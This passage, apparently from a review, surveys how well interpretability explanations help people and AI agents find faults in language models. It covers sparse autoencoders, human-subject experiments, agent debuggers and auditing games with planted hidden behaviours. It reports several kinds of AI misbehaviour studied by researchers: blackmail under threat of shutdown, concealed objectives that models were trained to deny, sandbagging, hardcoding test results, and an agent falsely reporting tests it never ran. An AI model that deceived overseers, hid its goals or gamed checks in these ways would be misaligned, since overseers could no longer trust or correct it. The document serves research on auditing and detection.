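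If Feature A helps with colour codes, suppressing it should change Claude's answer to a question about them. The researchers tested this by asking for the code for green. Suppressing Feature A changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). A developer who relied on the original labels might have spent a long time adjusting Feature A to try to change Claude's description of grass.

The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking components. In each group, only one component changed the answer when suppressed. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the components in each group by how likely they were to change the answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing averages 0.5, it scored 0.446 with the usual information and 0.355 when it also saw the later components. In a group of five, those scores correspond to average positions of about 2.8 and 2.4 for the right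 component. The extra information helps, but a developer would still have to test the candidates.

The researchers used the same approach to study a more serious behaviour, blackmail. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally refuses to blackmail anyone in a test where it faces shutdown. The researchers found several components related to desperation and strengthened each in turn. Only one made the model resort to blackmail, and it was the only one connected to components for acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening a component can push the model into a state it would never reach by itself, so the experiment shows what the component can do but not how often it causes trouble in normal use.

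A component may contribute to a model's answer even if suppressing it doesn't change the answer. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they disabled one layer of a language model, later layers could partly compensate. To rule this out, researchers would also have to suppress the components likely to compensate.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler methods

A developer who wants to change a model's behaviour also needs to know whether intervening on its internals works better than ordinary methods such as prompting. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of making two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 include a given concept in their answers. A language model judged whether each answer contained the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently. On a scale from 0 to 2, asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.89, and strengthening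 the matching component of a sparse autoencoder averaged about 0.17.

Sparse autoencoders were also worse at detecting concepts. One of the best methods subtracts a model's average activations on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it. Given one text of each kind, this method scored the text with the concept higher about 94% of the time, compared with 70% for sparse autoencoders. The concepts came from the sparse autoencoders' own labels, so unfamiliar concepts don't explain the poor results.

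Steering failures may have more to do with the labels than with the tool. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separated components that respond to a concept in the input from those that affect the output, much as Anthropic later did with the two components for green. Discarding the components with little effect on the output made steering two to three times as effective, close to methods trained on labelled examples. A developer should therefore check what a component does before concluding that the tool has failed.

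*MIB* (2025), by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, tested more directly whether methods find the right part of the model. Some of its tests copy activations from one run of a model to another. Suppose the correct answer is the second option in one multiple-choice question and the first option in another. If a researcher has found where the model keeps the position of the answer, copying the activations there from the run on the first question to the run on the other should make the model choose the second option in both. A method trained with examples of the variable in question did best. Components from sparse autoencoders did no better than the raw numbers in the model's activations.

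Google DeepMind was disappointed with sparse autoencoders partly because they did worse than ordinary probes at detecting unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tested both methods on harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. Ordinary probes on the activations worked almost perfectly, but probes that used a few sparse autoencoder components did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar requests. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed about half the gap. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found no consistent advantage for sparse autoencoders across 113 datasets, even when training examples were scarce or badly labelled.

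These probes detect information in the model, but their success doesn't show that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) warns researchers to be careful about what they conclude from the mere presence of information in a network. A reliable probe is enough for an engineer who only wants to block harmful requests, but a developer who wants to remove the cause needs an intervention.

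Barez and colleagues also list several known faults of sparse autoencoders. Some components never activate, some duplicate others, and one concept may split across several components. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of components. A developer who suppresses one component and sees no effect may have missed its duplicate. A colleague using a separately trained autoencoder might attribute the same behaviour to a different component.

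Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) replied to the negative results by arguing that sparse autoencoders are poor tools for acting on concepts people already know, but good ones for discovering concepts nobody has thought of. In the benchmarks above, the researchers chose the concept in advance, which favours simple probes and prompts. A developer who has no idea what an agent's bad sessions have in common might still learn more from a sparse autoencoder, and could then test the concepts it finds with simpler methods.

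Anthropic has kept working on sparse autoencoders. In June 2026, another edition of *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a version that averages over a whole turn of conversation. Newer methods, such as natural language autoencoders, describe activations in sentences, and these descriptions need the same tests.

### Faithful accounts that nobody can use

None of these tests measures whether an explanation helps a person. GPT-5.6 Sol was the monitor in most of OpenAI's tests, and Claude Opus 4.7 ranked Anthropic's components. A language model can read thousands of long transcripts, while an engineer investigating a failure might read a few. A monitor's success shows that the information is in the text, but the engineer may miss it.

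An explanation can do well on every measure and still be too complicated to use. For instance, a feature-attribution method might identify forty scattered words in a long prompt, and removing them might stop the false test reports without affecting the agent's other work. That would be good evidence of faithfulness, but the engineer can't give customers a prompt with forty words missing. To write a better prompt, they need to know what the words have in common, such as a demand for good news.

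Even a simple explanation can be unusable to someone who can't access the model's internals. Anthropic's researchers can suppress Feature B, but a power user who gets a wrong answer about a colour can't.

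## Whether explanations help technical readers: controlled experiments with people

Controlled experiments compare how well people do a task with and without an explanation. The task is usually to predict what a model will do, find a fault or repair one.

With the coding agent, a prediction task might describe a new programming job and ask people whether the agent will again report tests it never ran. This measures simulatability, or how well people can predict the agent's behaviour. A fault-finding task would give people the agent's log and ask what went wrong. In a repair task, people would change a prompt, a tool or the training data and see whether the false reports stop.

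Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at another. An engineer might correctly predict that the agent will make false reports in long sessions without knowing why, or might know why but not what to change. Repair is closest to what technical readers do at work, but few experiments test it.

### Predicting a model's answers

In a typical simulatability experiment, people predict a model's outputs first without explanations and then with them, and the score is the change in their accuracy. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested five explanation methods on models that classified text and tabular data. They found clear evidence of a benefit in very few cases, and people's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped.

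Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test on GPT-4's explanations of its own answers. Twenty-eight volunteers saw a yes-or-no question, like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", along with GPT-4's answer, and predicted how the model would answer a related question. With the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Even if each accuracy figure is based on 700 predictions, the two-point gain could easily be due to chance.

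The explanations helped when they stated a rule that also answered the related question. For example, GPT-4 had mentioned a programme that gives free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and a participant used this to predict the model's answer about which students are guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant, and led people to abandon correct predictions. A developer who reads why an agent skipped its tests in one session could similarly become overconfident about what it will do in the next.

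Experiments with people are slow, so many recent studies replace the human participants with a model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict the outputs of another with the same architecture, and measures how much explanations improve the accuracy of those predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini makes the predictions. Among explanations based on feature attribution, those that picked out whole sentences helped it most. Rewriting the explanations in more fluent prose did not necessarily make them more useful.

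Results like these may not hold for people. When Hong and Roth gave their task to language models, explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, compared with two points for people. The comparison isn't exact, because the volunteers saw only some of the items and the models could apparently decline to guess. But the models' yes-or-no predictions matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

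*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) also points out that language models can bypass the explanation. If a model can work out the answer by itself, its success is no evidence that the explanation would help a person.

### Data scientists and ready-made charts

The best-known warning about technical readers is *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020). Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists census data, a model that predicted income from it, and a standard tool that charted how each feature affected the predictions. The researchers had planted six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, so the predicted income jumped at that age.

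On average, the data scientists noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. The data scientists rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and commented, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Nobody did the task without a tool, so we can't tell from this part of the study whether the charts made people worse at it.

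The researchers then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave some of them charts with the labels rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the rearranged charts trusted the model less, but were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all the groups, only 18.3% gave the model a low rating for readiness. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model with nonsensical explanations.

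Adebayo and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanations could expose bugs planted in image classifiers. Feature attribution could reveal that a model was relying on the background, but it did not reliably identify mislabelled training examples. When people tried to pick out defective models, they mostly looked at the models' predictions and ignored the attributions. Adebayo and colleagues (2022) found that explanations were ineffective at revealing misleading cues that users did not already know about, especially cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. This is a problem for developers, who often turn to explanations because they don't know what is wrong.

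A later experiment included the comparison missing from the study of 11 data scientists. Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, divided 119 machine-learning practitioners into five groups and asked them questions about similar census data. One group got an ordinary model and some hints, and had to write code for any charts they wanted. Two groups got ready-made charts, and two got interactive tools.

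People with ready-made charts spent a fifth of the time on the task, and their answers were 17% less accurate. People who used the interactive tools, which were meant to encourage more careful thought, also gave less accurate answers and put in more effort.

Kaur and colleagues think that people settle for an answer that seems good enough. They illustrate this with a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The model predicts that a 37-year-old in first class survived, and the reader has to find a change that would reverse the prediction. A reader who looks only at the chart for age could easily choose to raise the age to 70, but that wouldn't work for someone travelling first class.

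The group without ready-made charts could still make charts, so the experiment doesn't show that people are better off without explanations. Writing the code may have made them think about what they were looking for. Saving four-fifths of the time may also be worth some loss of accuracy when little depends on the answer. The experiment used models of tabular data with about a dozen features, so the results may not hold for language models.

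### Finding the fault in an agent's log

Recent experiments with language models have focused on agents, whose logs can be very long. In *AgentStepper*, Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested a debugger that shows an agent's run as two parallel conversations, one with the language model and one with the tools. It also summarizes each message in one sentence and keeps a history of every change to the code. The participants were 12 computer science students, half of them PhD candidates. Six used the debugger, and six read the raw logs in a regular code editor.

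Participants' median score on questions about what an agent had done was 67% with the debugger and 64% without it. The difference was larger when they had 12 minutes to find a bug in the agent's own program. They succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts with the debugger and in 2 of 12 without it.

In one of these tasks, a tool reported that it had changed the code when it hadn't. The raw log contained the success message, but the debugger's history showed that the code was unchanged. As with the false test report, the most useful evidence was a record that did not depend on the message.

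Hutter and Pradel report that the improvement was statistically significant for each of the two bugs. But each bug was found by three of the five people with the debugger and one of the six without it. If the debugger made no difference, a result at least that favourable would occur about 20% of the time, by an exact test. The study is better evidence that this kind of record can help than of how much it helps.

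AGDebugger, the tool presented in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, had no clear effect on how well people found errors. Six people experienced with language models looked for errors in two failed runs by a team of agents. For one run, they could rewind the team to an earlier message, edit that message and watch what happened next. For the other, they used a simpler version that couldn't rewind. They described the errors equally well with both versions, but five of the six preferred the full tool.

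They may not have had time to benefit from it. They spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before trying an edit, although the logs were only 6,000 to 7,000 words long.

### Repairing the fault

Eight other people used AGDebugger to try to repair one of the failed runs. In one run, the agents had to find the New York Yankee with the most walks in the 1977 baseball season and report how many at bats he had. They got it wrong partly because the web-browsing agent misread a table. Participants received a list of known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the agents to the right answer. Two of the eight succeeded.

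Participants still rated the rewinding feature 4.9 out of 5 on average. They said that changing a message and watching the result helped them understand how the agents worked, which may well be true. But nobody attempted the repair without the tool, so we can't tell whether two successes out of eight was an improvement.

Most of their edits made an instruction more specific. Both people who succeeded edited a message near the start of the run. One told the agents to sort the table before reading it, and the other told them to write code instead of searching the web.

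Other attempts failed because participants didn't know enough about the agents. The web-browsing agent could carry out only one step per instruction, but some people told it to do several things before responding. The tool also let participants change the agents' settings, but nobody did, apparently because they were afraid of breaking something. The participants had technical backgrounds, but they needed to know about this particular system, not just language models in general.

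Participants also struggled to tell whether an edit had worked, because agents can behave differently on each run even when nothing has changed. An engineer can check by running both versions repeatedly. Even if the edit helped, it fixed only that task, and the engineer still has to turn it into a permanent change to a prompt or a tool.

### Explanations of a model's internals

Experiments on explanations of a model's internals have mostly tested whether people understand them, not whether they can use them to fix anything. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) introduces a website that presents three analyses of a language model, with charts and AI-written explanations of the charts. Eighteen computer science undergraduates answered three multiple-choice questions about each analysis. Those with the least experience of language models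 averaged 95%, and those with the most averaged 100%.

Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the website helped novices understand the analyses almost as well as experienced users. But they report no scores for students who answered without the AI-written explanations. Easy questions would have produced the same result, because experience makes little difference when nearly everyone gets nearly everything right. The students also often relied on the person running the session for context, which an engineer at work could not do.

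In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave three interpretability researchers a much harder job. A sparse autoencoder had broken one layer of Google's Gemma 2 into 16,384 components, and language models had written descriptions of them. The researchers had to decide which descriptions were accurate and what was wrong with the others. Each researcher spent about two hours on this and gave roughly 100 components a final label by hand. A classifier then used that researcher's labels to sort the rest.

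The experts could spot faults that no single description would have shown. For example, one component was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "static", but not on "state", which had a separate component. Each description was accurate, but a developer who suppressed the first component to remove the whole group of words would not have removed "state".

On a scale where 1 is perfect, the experts' and classifier's labels together scored between 0.37 and 0.41, barely better than the 0.36 of a fully automatic method. The labels the experts assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those the classifier assigned scored 0.23 to 0.29. The experts' judgment was therefore valuable for the components they had looked at, but the classifier extended it poorly to others.

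More worryingly, some components were active on texts that had nothing in common, and the automatic method passed 58% of these components as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of them.

Pooling the three experts' labels raised the score to 0.62. That score overstates how well pooling would work on all 16,384 components, because Kim and colleagues calculated the scores only on components that at least one expert had labelled by hand. One of the researchers also decided on the correct answers after consulting Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores measure agreement with that person's judgment.

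One expert misjudged some AI-written descriptions after reading them before the texts. For one component, the expert saw the suggested description "missing", searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and rejected the description. Later the expert noticed that the texts expressed the idea in phrases such as "citation omitted". The expert reversed three labels after mistakes of this kind. The other two experts looked at the texts first and did not have this problem, so developers who check AI-written descriptions should probably look at the texts first too.

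### What expertise changes

Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, compared ten software developers with up to five years of experience and ten non-technical readers who worked in product management, design or data annotation. Each person examined three failures by a coding agent: one with only the raw log, one with the log and a chatbot they could ask to explain it, and one with a structured report containing a diagram of the run, an explanation and recommended fixes.

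| What the reader had | Cause identified: technical | Cause identified: non-technical | Quality of proposed fix (1–5): technical | Quality of proposed fix (1–5): non-technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw log | 42% | 18% | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| Log and chatbot explanation | 68% | 52% | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Structured report | 89% | 76% | 4.3 | 3.8 |

The developers did better than the non-technical readers in every condition, but the gap in identifying the cause narrowed from 24 percentage points with the raw log to 13 with the report. Non-technical readers with the report did better than developers with a chatbot. Expertise seems to matter most when readers have to work out the explanation themselves.

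These numbers probably overstate how much the report helped. It included recommended fixes, so readers could get a high score by copying them. Two reviewers marked the proposals, which is weaker evidence than running the agent again. The failures may also have been unusually easy to explain. In 18 of the 32 that Joshi collected, the agent had run out of permitted steps, and some scenarios allowed it only one or two. The paper's counts of planning failures also conflict, with one out of 32 in one place and 43.8% in another.

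Expertise helped in some other experiments but not in all of them. In Hutter and Pradel's study, people who knew more about agents generally understood the run better, whichever tool they used. Experience also made data scientists more wary of the rearranged charts in the 2020 study. But in Kaur and colleagues' 2024 experiment, experience with machine learning or explanation tools did not make people less likely to settle for plausible answers. The people who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. Perhaps experience helps readers notice when an explanation makes no sense, but not when a plausible one leaves something out.

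Expertise may also cause errors. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) reports that people with technical knowledge of computing differed from others in how confident they felt about a system's explanations and how understandable they found them. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared people with and without a background in AI and found that both groups put unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. These studies measured how people perceived explanations, not whether they could find or repair a fault.

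For several important kinds of explanation, none of these experiments compared the groups. Hong and Roth did not report their volunteers' results by expertise, so we don't know whether an engineer would learn more from a chain of thought than a clerk would. Everyone who tested AGDebugger, AgentStepper, ELIA and DECODE had a technical background. End users would probably find these tools harder, but they might also be less likely to assume they understood them.

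### Larger groups and more realistic work

Most of these experiments were too small to detect anything but a very large effect. Suppose an explanation raises the share of engineers who find a fault from 40% to 60%, which would be a valuable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a study would need almost 100 people with the explanation and as many without. Kaur and colleagues' 119 practitioners were split into five groups, and Hutter and Pradel had six people in each of their groups.

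The models and tasks were also easier than many that engineers now face. Joshi's agent used GPT-4 to solve short programming problems, and Hong and Roth's volunteers predicted GPT-4's answers. The logs in the AGDebugger study were short too. Hutter and Pradel cite research in which average run length ranged from 23,000 to 1.2 million tokens, depending on the agent. If people need ten minutes to read 7,000 words, they can't read a million-token log before deciding what to fix, so a good summary might help them much more than it helped anyone in these experiments. A bad summary would also do more harm, because nobody would have time to check it.

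Short sessions could make a tool look worse or better than it is. Hutter and Pradel's participants had three minutes to get used to the debugger, and none of them had built the agents they were debugging. An engineer who used it every day on a familiar system might find more bugs, or might stop reading the details and trust the summaries.

An AI company could test whether explanations help its own engineers. It could attach explanations to a random half of the agent failures they investigate, record how long each repair takes, and rerun the agent a few weeks later to see whether the fault has returned.

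## Whether explanations uncover a known hidden flaw: audits with planted behaviour

When engineers repair a real fault, they may never learn whether the explanation they followed identified its cause. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault themselves, in what they call an auditing game. One group trains a model to misbehave in a particular way and to conceal it. A second group, which isn't told what the behaviour is, then searches for it with a given set of tools. Because the first group knows the answer, it can check the second group's conclusions and measure how much each tool helped.

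One group might train the coding agent to say that tests passed whenever the user mentions a deadline, even if they failed, and to deny doing this when asked. The investigators would know only that something could be wrong. They might chat with the agent, examine its activations or search its training data, and they would succeed if they found that mentioning a deadline triggers the false reports.

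### A model that exploited its graders

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted a motive that produced dozens of odd behaviours. AI companies often train a language model using a reward model, which scores the language model's answers. The researchers taught a version of Claude to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it.

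They first trained it on invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, but one was an aversion to recommending that people see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal this. An investigator who noticed chocolate in an omelette recipe had found one bias, but still had to work out what connected it to the others.

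Three of the four teams found the hidden objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and attempts to trick the model into revealing the objective. The fourth team had only black-box access and failed. One failure is weak evidence that access made the difference, since the teams also had different members. But Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that interpretability tools had helped in this game by leading auditors back to the training data that revealed the objective. Few outside researchers have the training data needed to do this.

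Games with human investigators are hard to repeat, because nobody can play again after learning the answer. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a search for models that deliberately did badly on tests. The search involved ten models and one team of investigators, too few to estimate how often a method would succeed. Several methods looked promising afterwards, when the researchers already knew which models were underperforming, but that doesn't show they would have worked during the game.

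### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human investigators with an AI agent, which can start afresh as often as researchers like. They planted 14 behaviours in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, inventing citations, subtly favouring Russia's interests, and praising only users who work at Anthropic.

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. One method showed the model examples of evasive answers, and the other also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gave 56 models. The document-trained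 models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this extra training, and on about 2% after the version that penalised confessions.

The investigator, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition, and in most it had one extra tool. It audited each model 16 times per condition. An audit succeeded if any of the investigator's ten final guesses was right.

| Extra tool | What the tool does | Success |
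|---|---|---|
| None | Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | Has the model continue many pieces of raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | Has the model write many messages as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | Forces the model to begin many replies with chosen words | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | The investigator has to write each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
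| Petri summaries | Describes 50 suspicious conversations found by an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes activations to push the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

In a "scaffolded" tool, a second AI model writes up to 100 varied inputs, and the tool runs them all and returns the results together. The three scaffolded tools did best, and none needs access to activations. But they need more than an ordinary chat window, so a power user of a commercial chatbot could not simply copy them.

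Scaffolding helped largely because the investigator used the same techniques poorly when it had to write the inputs itself. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the investigator never tried it. When it could choose the first words of a reply, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. A hundred varied inputs are more likely than the investigator's own inputs to include one that triggers a rare behaviour. For example, when the model that favoured Anthropic's staff wrote messages as a user, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to test how the model treated people from different companies, and the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one version and 14 of 16 of another. None of the tools that read or changed activations helped the investigator find this behaviour.

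The white-box tools were more useful on easier targets. On document-trained models that had only seen examples of evasive answers, the average success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to 46.9% with a white-box tool. Sparse autoencoder components about AI governance helped the investigator find one model's hidden hostility to AI regulation, raising its success from 1 in 16 audits to 8 in 16. But with two of the scaffolded tools, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 audits of the same model. On models trained with the stricter method, the investigator was slightly less successful with white-box tools than with chat alone.

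How researchers planted a behaviour mattered as much as the choice of tool. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in more than 80% of audits of document-trained models, perhaps because continuing raw text resembles the way those models learned the behaviour. Average success was only 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then had the stricter training against confessing. Nine of the twelve extra tools did worse than chat alone, and the best improved on it by only 2.1 percentage points. A developer who doesn't know how a real flaw arose can't tell which of these results to expect.

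### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool's output without an investigator. In one test, a judge who already knew the hidden behaviour decided whether the output pointed to it. Some tools did well on this test but did not make the investigator more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One reason was that the investigator failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its program. The sparse autoencoder found components for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. These were an excellent clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew steadily more enthusiastic over a conversation. The Petri summaries described this directly, but the investigator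 mistook it for sycophancy.

Tools also distracted the investigator. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. With Petri, the investigator was much better at finding a model that deferred to users' mistakes (41 of 64 audits, compared with 17), but worse at finding one with a hidden concern for animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). Honesty steering was even more misleading, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

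This gap limits what the tests of faithfulness described earlier can establish. A clue is easy to recognise for someone who already knows the answer, but a developer facing an unexplained fault does not know it. The investigator was also a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less scaffolding. But Barez and colleagues report in their November 2026 review that current tools for reading a model's internals still give investigating agents no clear advantage.

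### Turning activations into sentences

A list of components is hard to interpret, so Anthropic developed a tool that describes activations in ordinary prose. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how it works.

The method uses three copies of a language model. The first, called the target, reads a text, and the researchers record its activations at one token. The second copy, the verbalizer, receives those activations and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The third copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original activations. The closer it gets, the greater the verbalizer's reward. Training repeats this over a large collection of texts, so the verbalizer learns to write descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The researchers measure success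 as follows:

score = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's versions reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can score well without being true, or even readable. The two copies could invent a private code, so the researchers first trained both on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 to start the verbalizer off with normal prose. In some early experiments without this step, the text became gibberish while the score improved. The researchers also paraphrased the finished descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The score fell only slightly, so most of the useful information was probably in the ordinary meaning of the words.

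Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then tried natural language autoencoders on the reward-exploiting model from the 2025 game. The investigator, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases of reward models. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with the autoencoders and less than 3% of the time without them, even when it had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read the descriptions of the model's activations and found a mention of known reward-model biases.

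This is an improvement, since the winning method in 2025 depended on the training data. But at least 85% of the audits failed. If audits were independent, a developer who ran ten would have a 72% to 80% chance of at least one success. Most of the ten reports would be wrong, though, and the developer would need some other way to identify the right one.

The researchers also knew in advance which layer to read, which a developer auditing an unfamiliar model would not. Earlier work had located a component for reward-model bias in a layer just before the model's midpoint, and they read activations from that layer. Versions trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them.

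When the investigator could search the pretraining documents, it often found the fictional study almost immediately, and the new tool didn't help. The investigator did worse with all the training data than with the pretraining documents alone. It apparently assumed that the flaw came from the later stages of training and spent most of its time searching the data from those stages.

### When the description is wrong

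Natural language autoencoders can produce descriptions with false details. In one example, Claude received the first line of a couplet about a carrot, and the description quoted a phrase that was not in the text, "Wearing my white jacket". Another description, for a passage about Korean royal history, named a historical source that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the general theme was usually right even when the details were false, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred across several tokens. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and confirming anything important by another method.

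An invented thought is much harder to catch than an invented quotation, which a reader can check against the original text. If the description of the coding agent's activations mentioned a plan to deceive the user, no transcript could confirm it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the verbalizer could infer things the activations do not contain, which is the danger yogesh had emphasised in the blog post.

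More training may not reduce false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as training continued. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) studied other companies' models and found that the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour with training, but also contained more unsupported details. Chen proposes a different training signal that keeps most of the benefit while slowing the growth in unsupported details.

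*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that a description can contain enough information to reconstruct the activations without explaining what they do. For example, "a programming session with a deadline on Friday" might be enough to rebuild the coding agent's activations, but the developer still wouldn't know whether the deadline caused the false report.

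According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an independently developed version of the method produced descriptions that identified the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. But simple probes classified the same activations better, and the method's developer concluded that the high score mostly confirmed that the cycle worked, "not that the descriptions are good".

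Editing the descriptions gives better evidence that at least some of them capture something that influences Claude's output. The description for the carrot couplet suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations. Claude then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house", though only about half the time.

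A developer might also use the tool's descriptions only as a source of ideas, then test those ideas in other ways. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) doubt that the tool is needed even for this in *Would this change your answer?*. They took four cases in which it had suggested the cause of some behaviour. In one, Claude had answered an English prompt in Russian because of faulty training data. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without mentioning the cause, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the published cause was among a model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. People who knew the causes wrote the descriptions given to the models, which may have made guessing easier. Still, asking a chatbot for five guesses takes far less computation than training two more copies of a model.

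### One word or a whole turn

An accurate tool can still produce far too much to read. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for every token it explains, so a 10,000-token transcript would produce 5 million tokens of description. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem because they usually list active components for each token separately, and many of these components concern only grammar or particular words.

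In June 2026 Anthropic published a comparison of this approach with a simpler one, which averages the activations over a whole conversation turn and lists components for the average. In one example, a model wrongly claimed that 95 was the highest number below 100 without the digit 9. The components for individual tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, but those for the whole turn included one for incorrect answers to number puzzles, which a developer would want to know about.

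Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged lists of turn-level and token-level components on 2,000 turns. Given a list and ten candidate texts, it identified the right text 74% of the time from turn-level lists and 95% of the time from token-level lists. But when asked which list described a turn more completely, it preferred the turn-level list 77% of the time. The full paper, *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (Der, Kamath and Thompson, 2026), reports 79.7% for this preference.

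The first test rewards distinctive details, and the second rewards breadth, because the judge compared each list with a summary of the turn's content, form and tone. Neither test measures whether anyone finds a fault faster. But the results suggest that a developer with a long log could first use turn-level components to find which of the coding agent's 200 turns contained an unsupported claim of success, then use token-level ones to find which words in that turn to examine.

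Averaging also makes it easier to trace how earlier turns affected a later one. For a conversation of ten turns and 250 tokens, Der and colleagues estimate that a diagram covering four layers would start with about 5,000 components instead of 128,000. When they changed components and measured the effects, the turn-level diagrams predicted those effects less accurately than the token-level ones, so a developer should still confirm the result by experiment.

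### When the reader is an AI agent

The readers in most of these studies were AI agents, which may need a different form of explanation than people do. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic-imodels* that data scientists' tools often produce charts, which people like but agents may struggle to read. The researchers had coding agents design new statistical models for tables of data. They aimed to make each model predict accurately and print a description from which a language model could work out what the statistical model would do.

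For example, a simple model might print the equation y = 2.98x₀ + 1.97x₁ + 0.03x₂ + 0.01. A language model given only this line would have to predict y when x₀ is 2 and the other inputs are 0 (5.97). Other questions asked which input mattered most, or what input would produce a given output. Singh and colleagues kept 157 of their 200 questions out of the design process, to check that the descriptions did not just supply memorised answers.

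They then gave the new models to four data-analysis agents, which scored 8% to 73% higher on a set of realistic problems than they did with standard tools. GPT-4o graded the work against analyses by human experts, so the size of the gain depends on its judgment. The new models were small statistical models whose printed descriptions contained everything needed to predict their behaviour, and no readable description of a large language model could be that complete.

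AI readers can be misled in similar ways to human ones. The investigator relied on Petri's summaries much as the practitioners settled for ready-made charts. Whether an explanation helps can also depend on the reader's ability. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the explanations helped weak AI readers predict what the models would do but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

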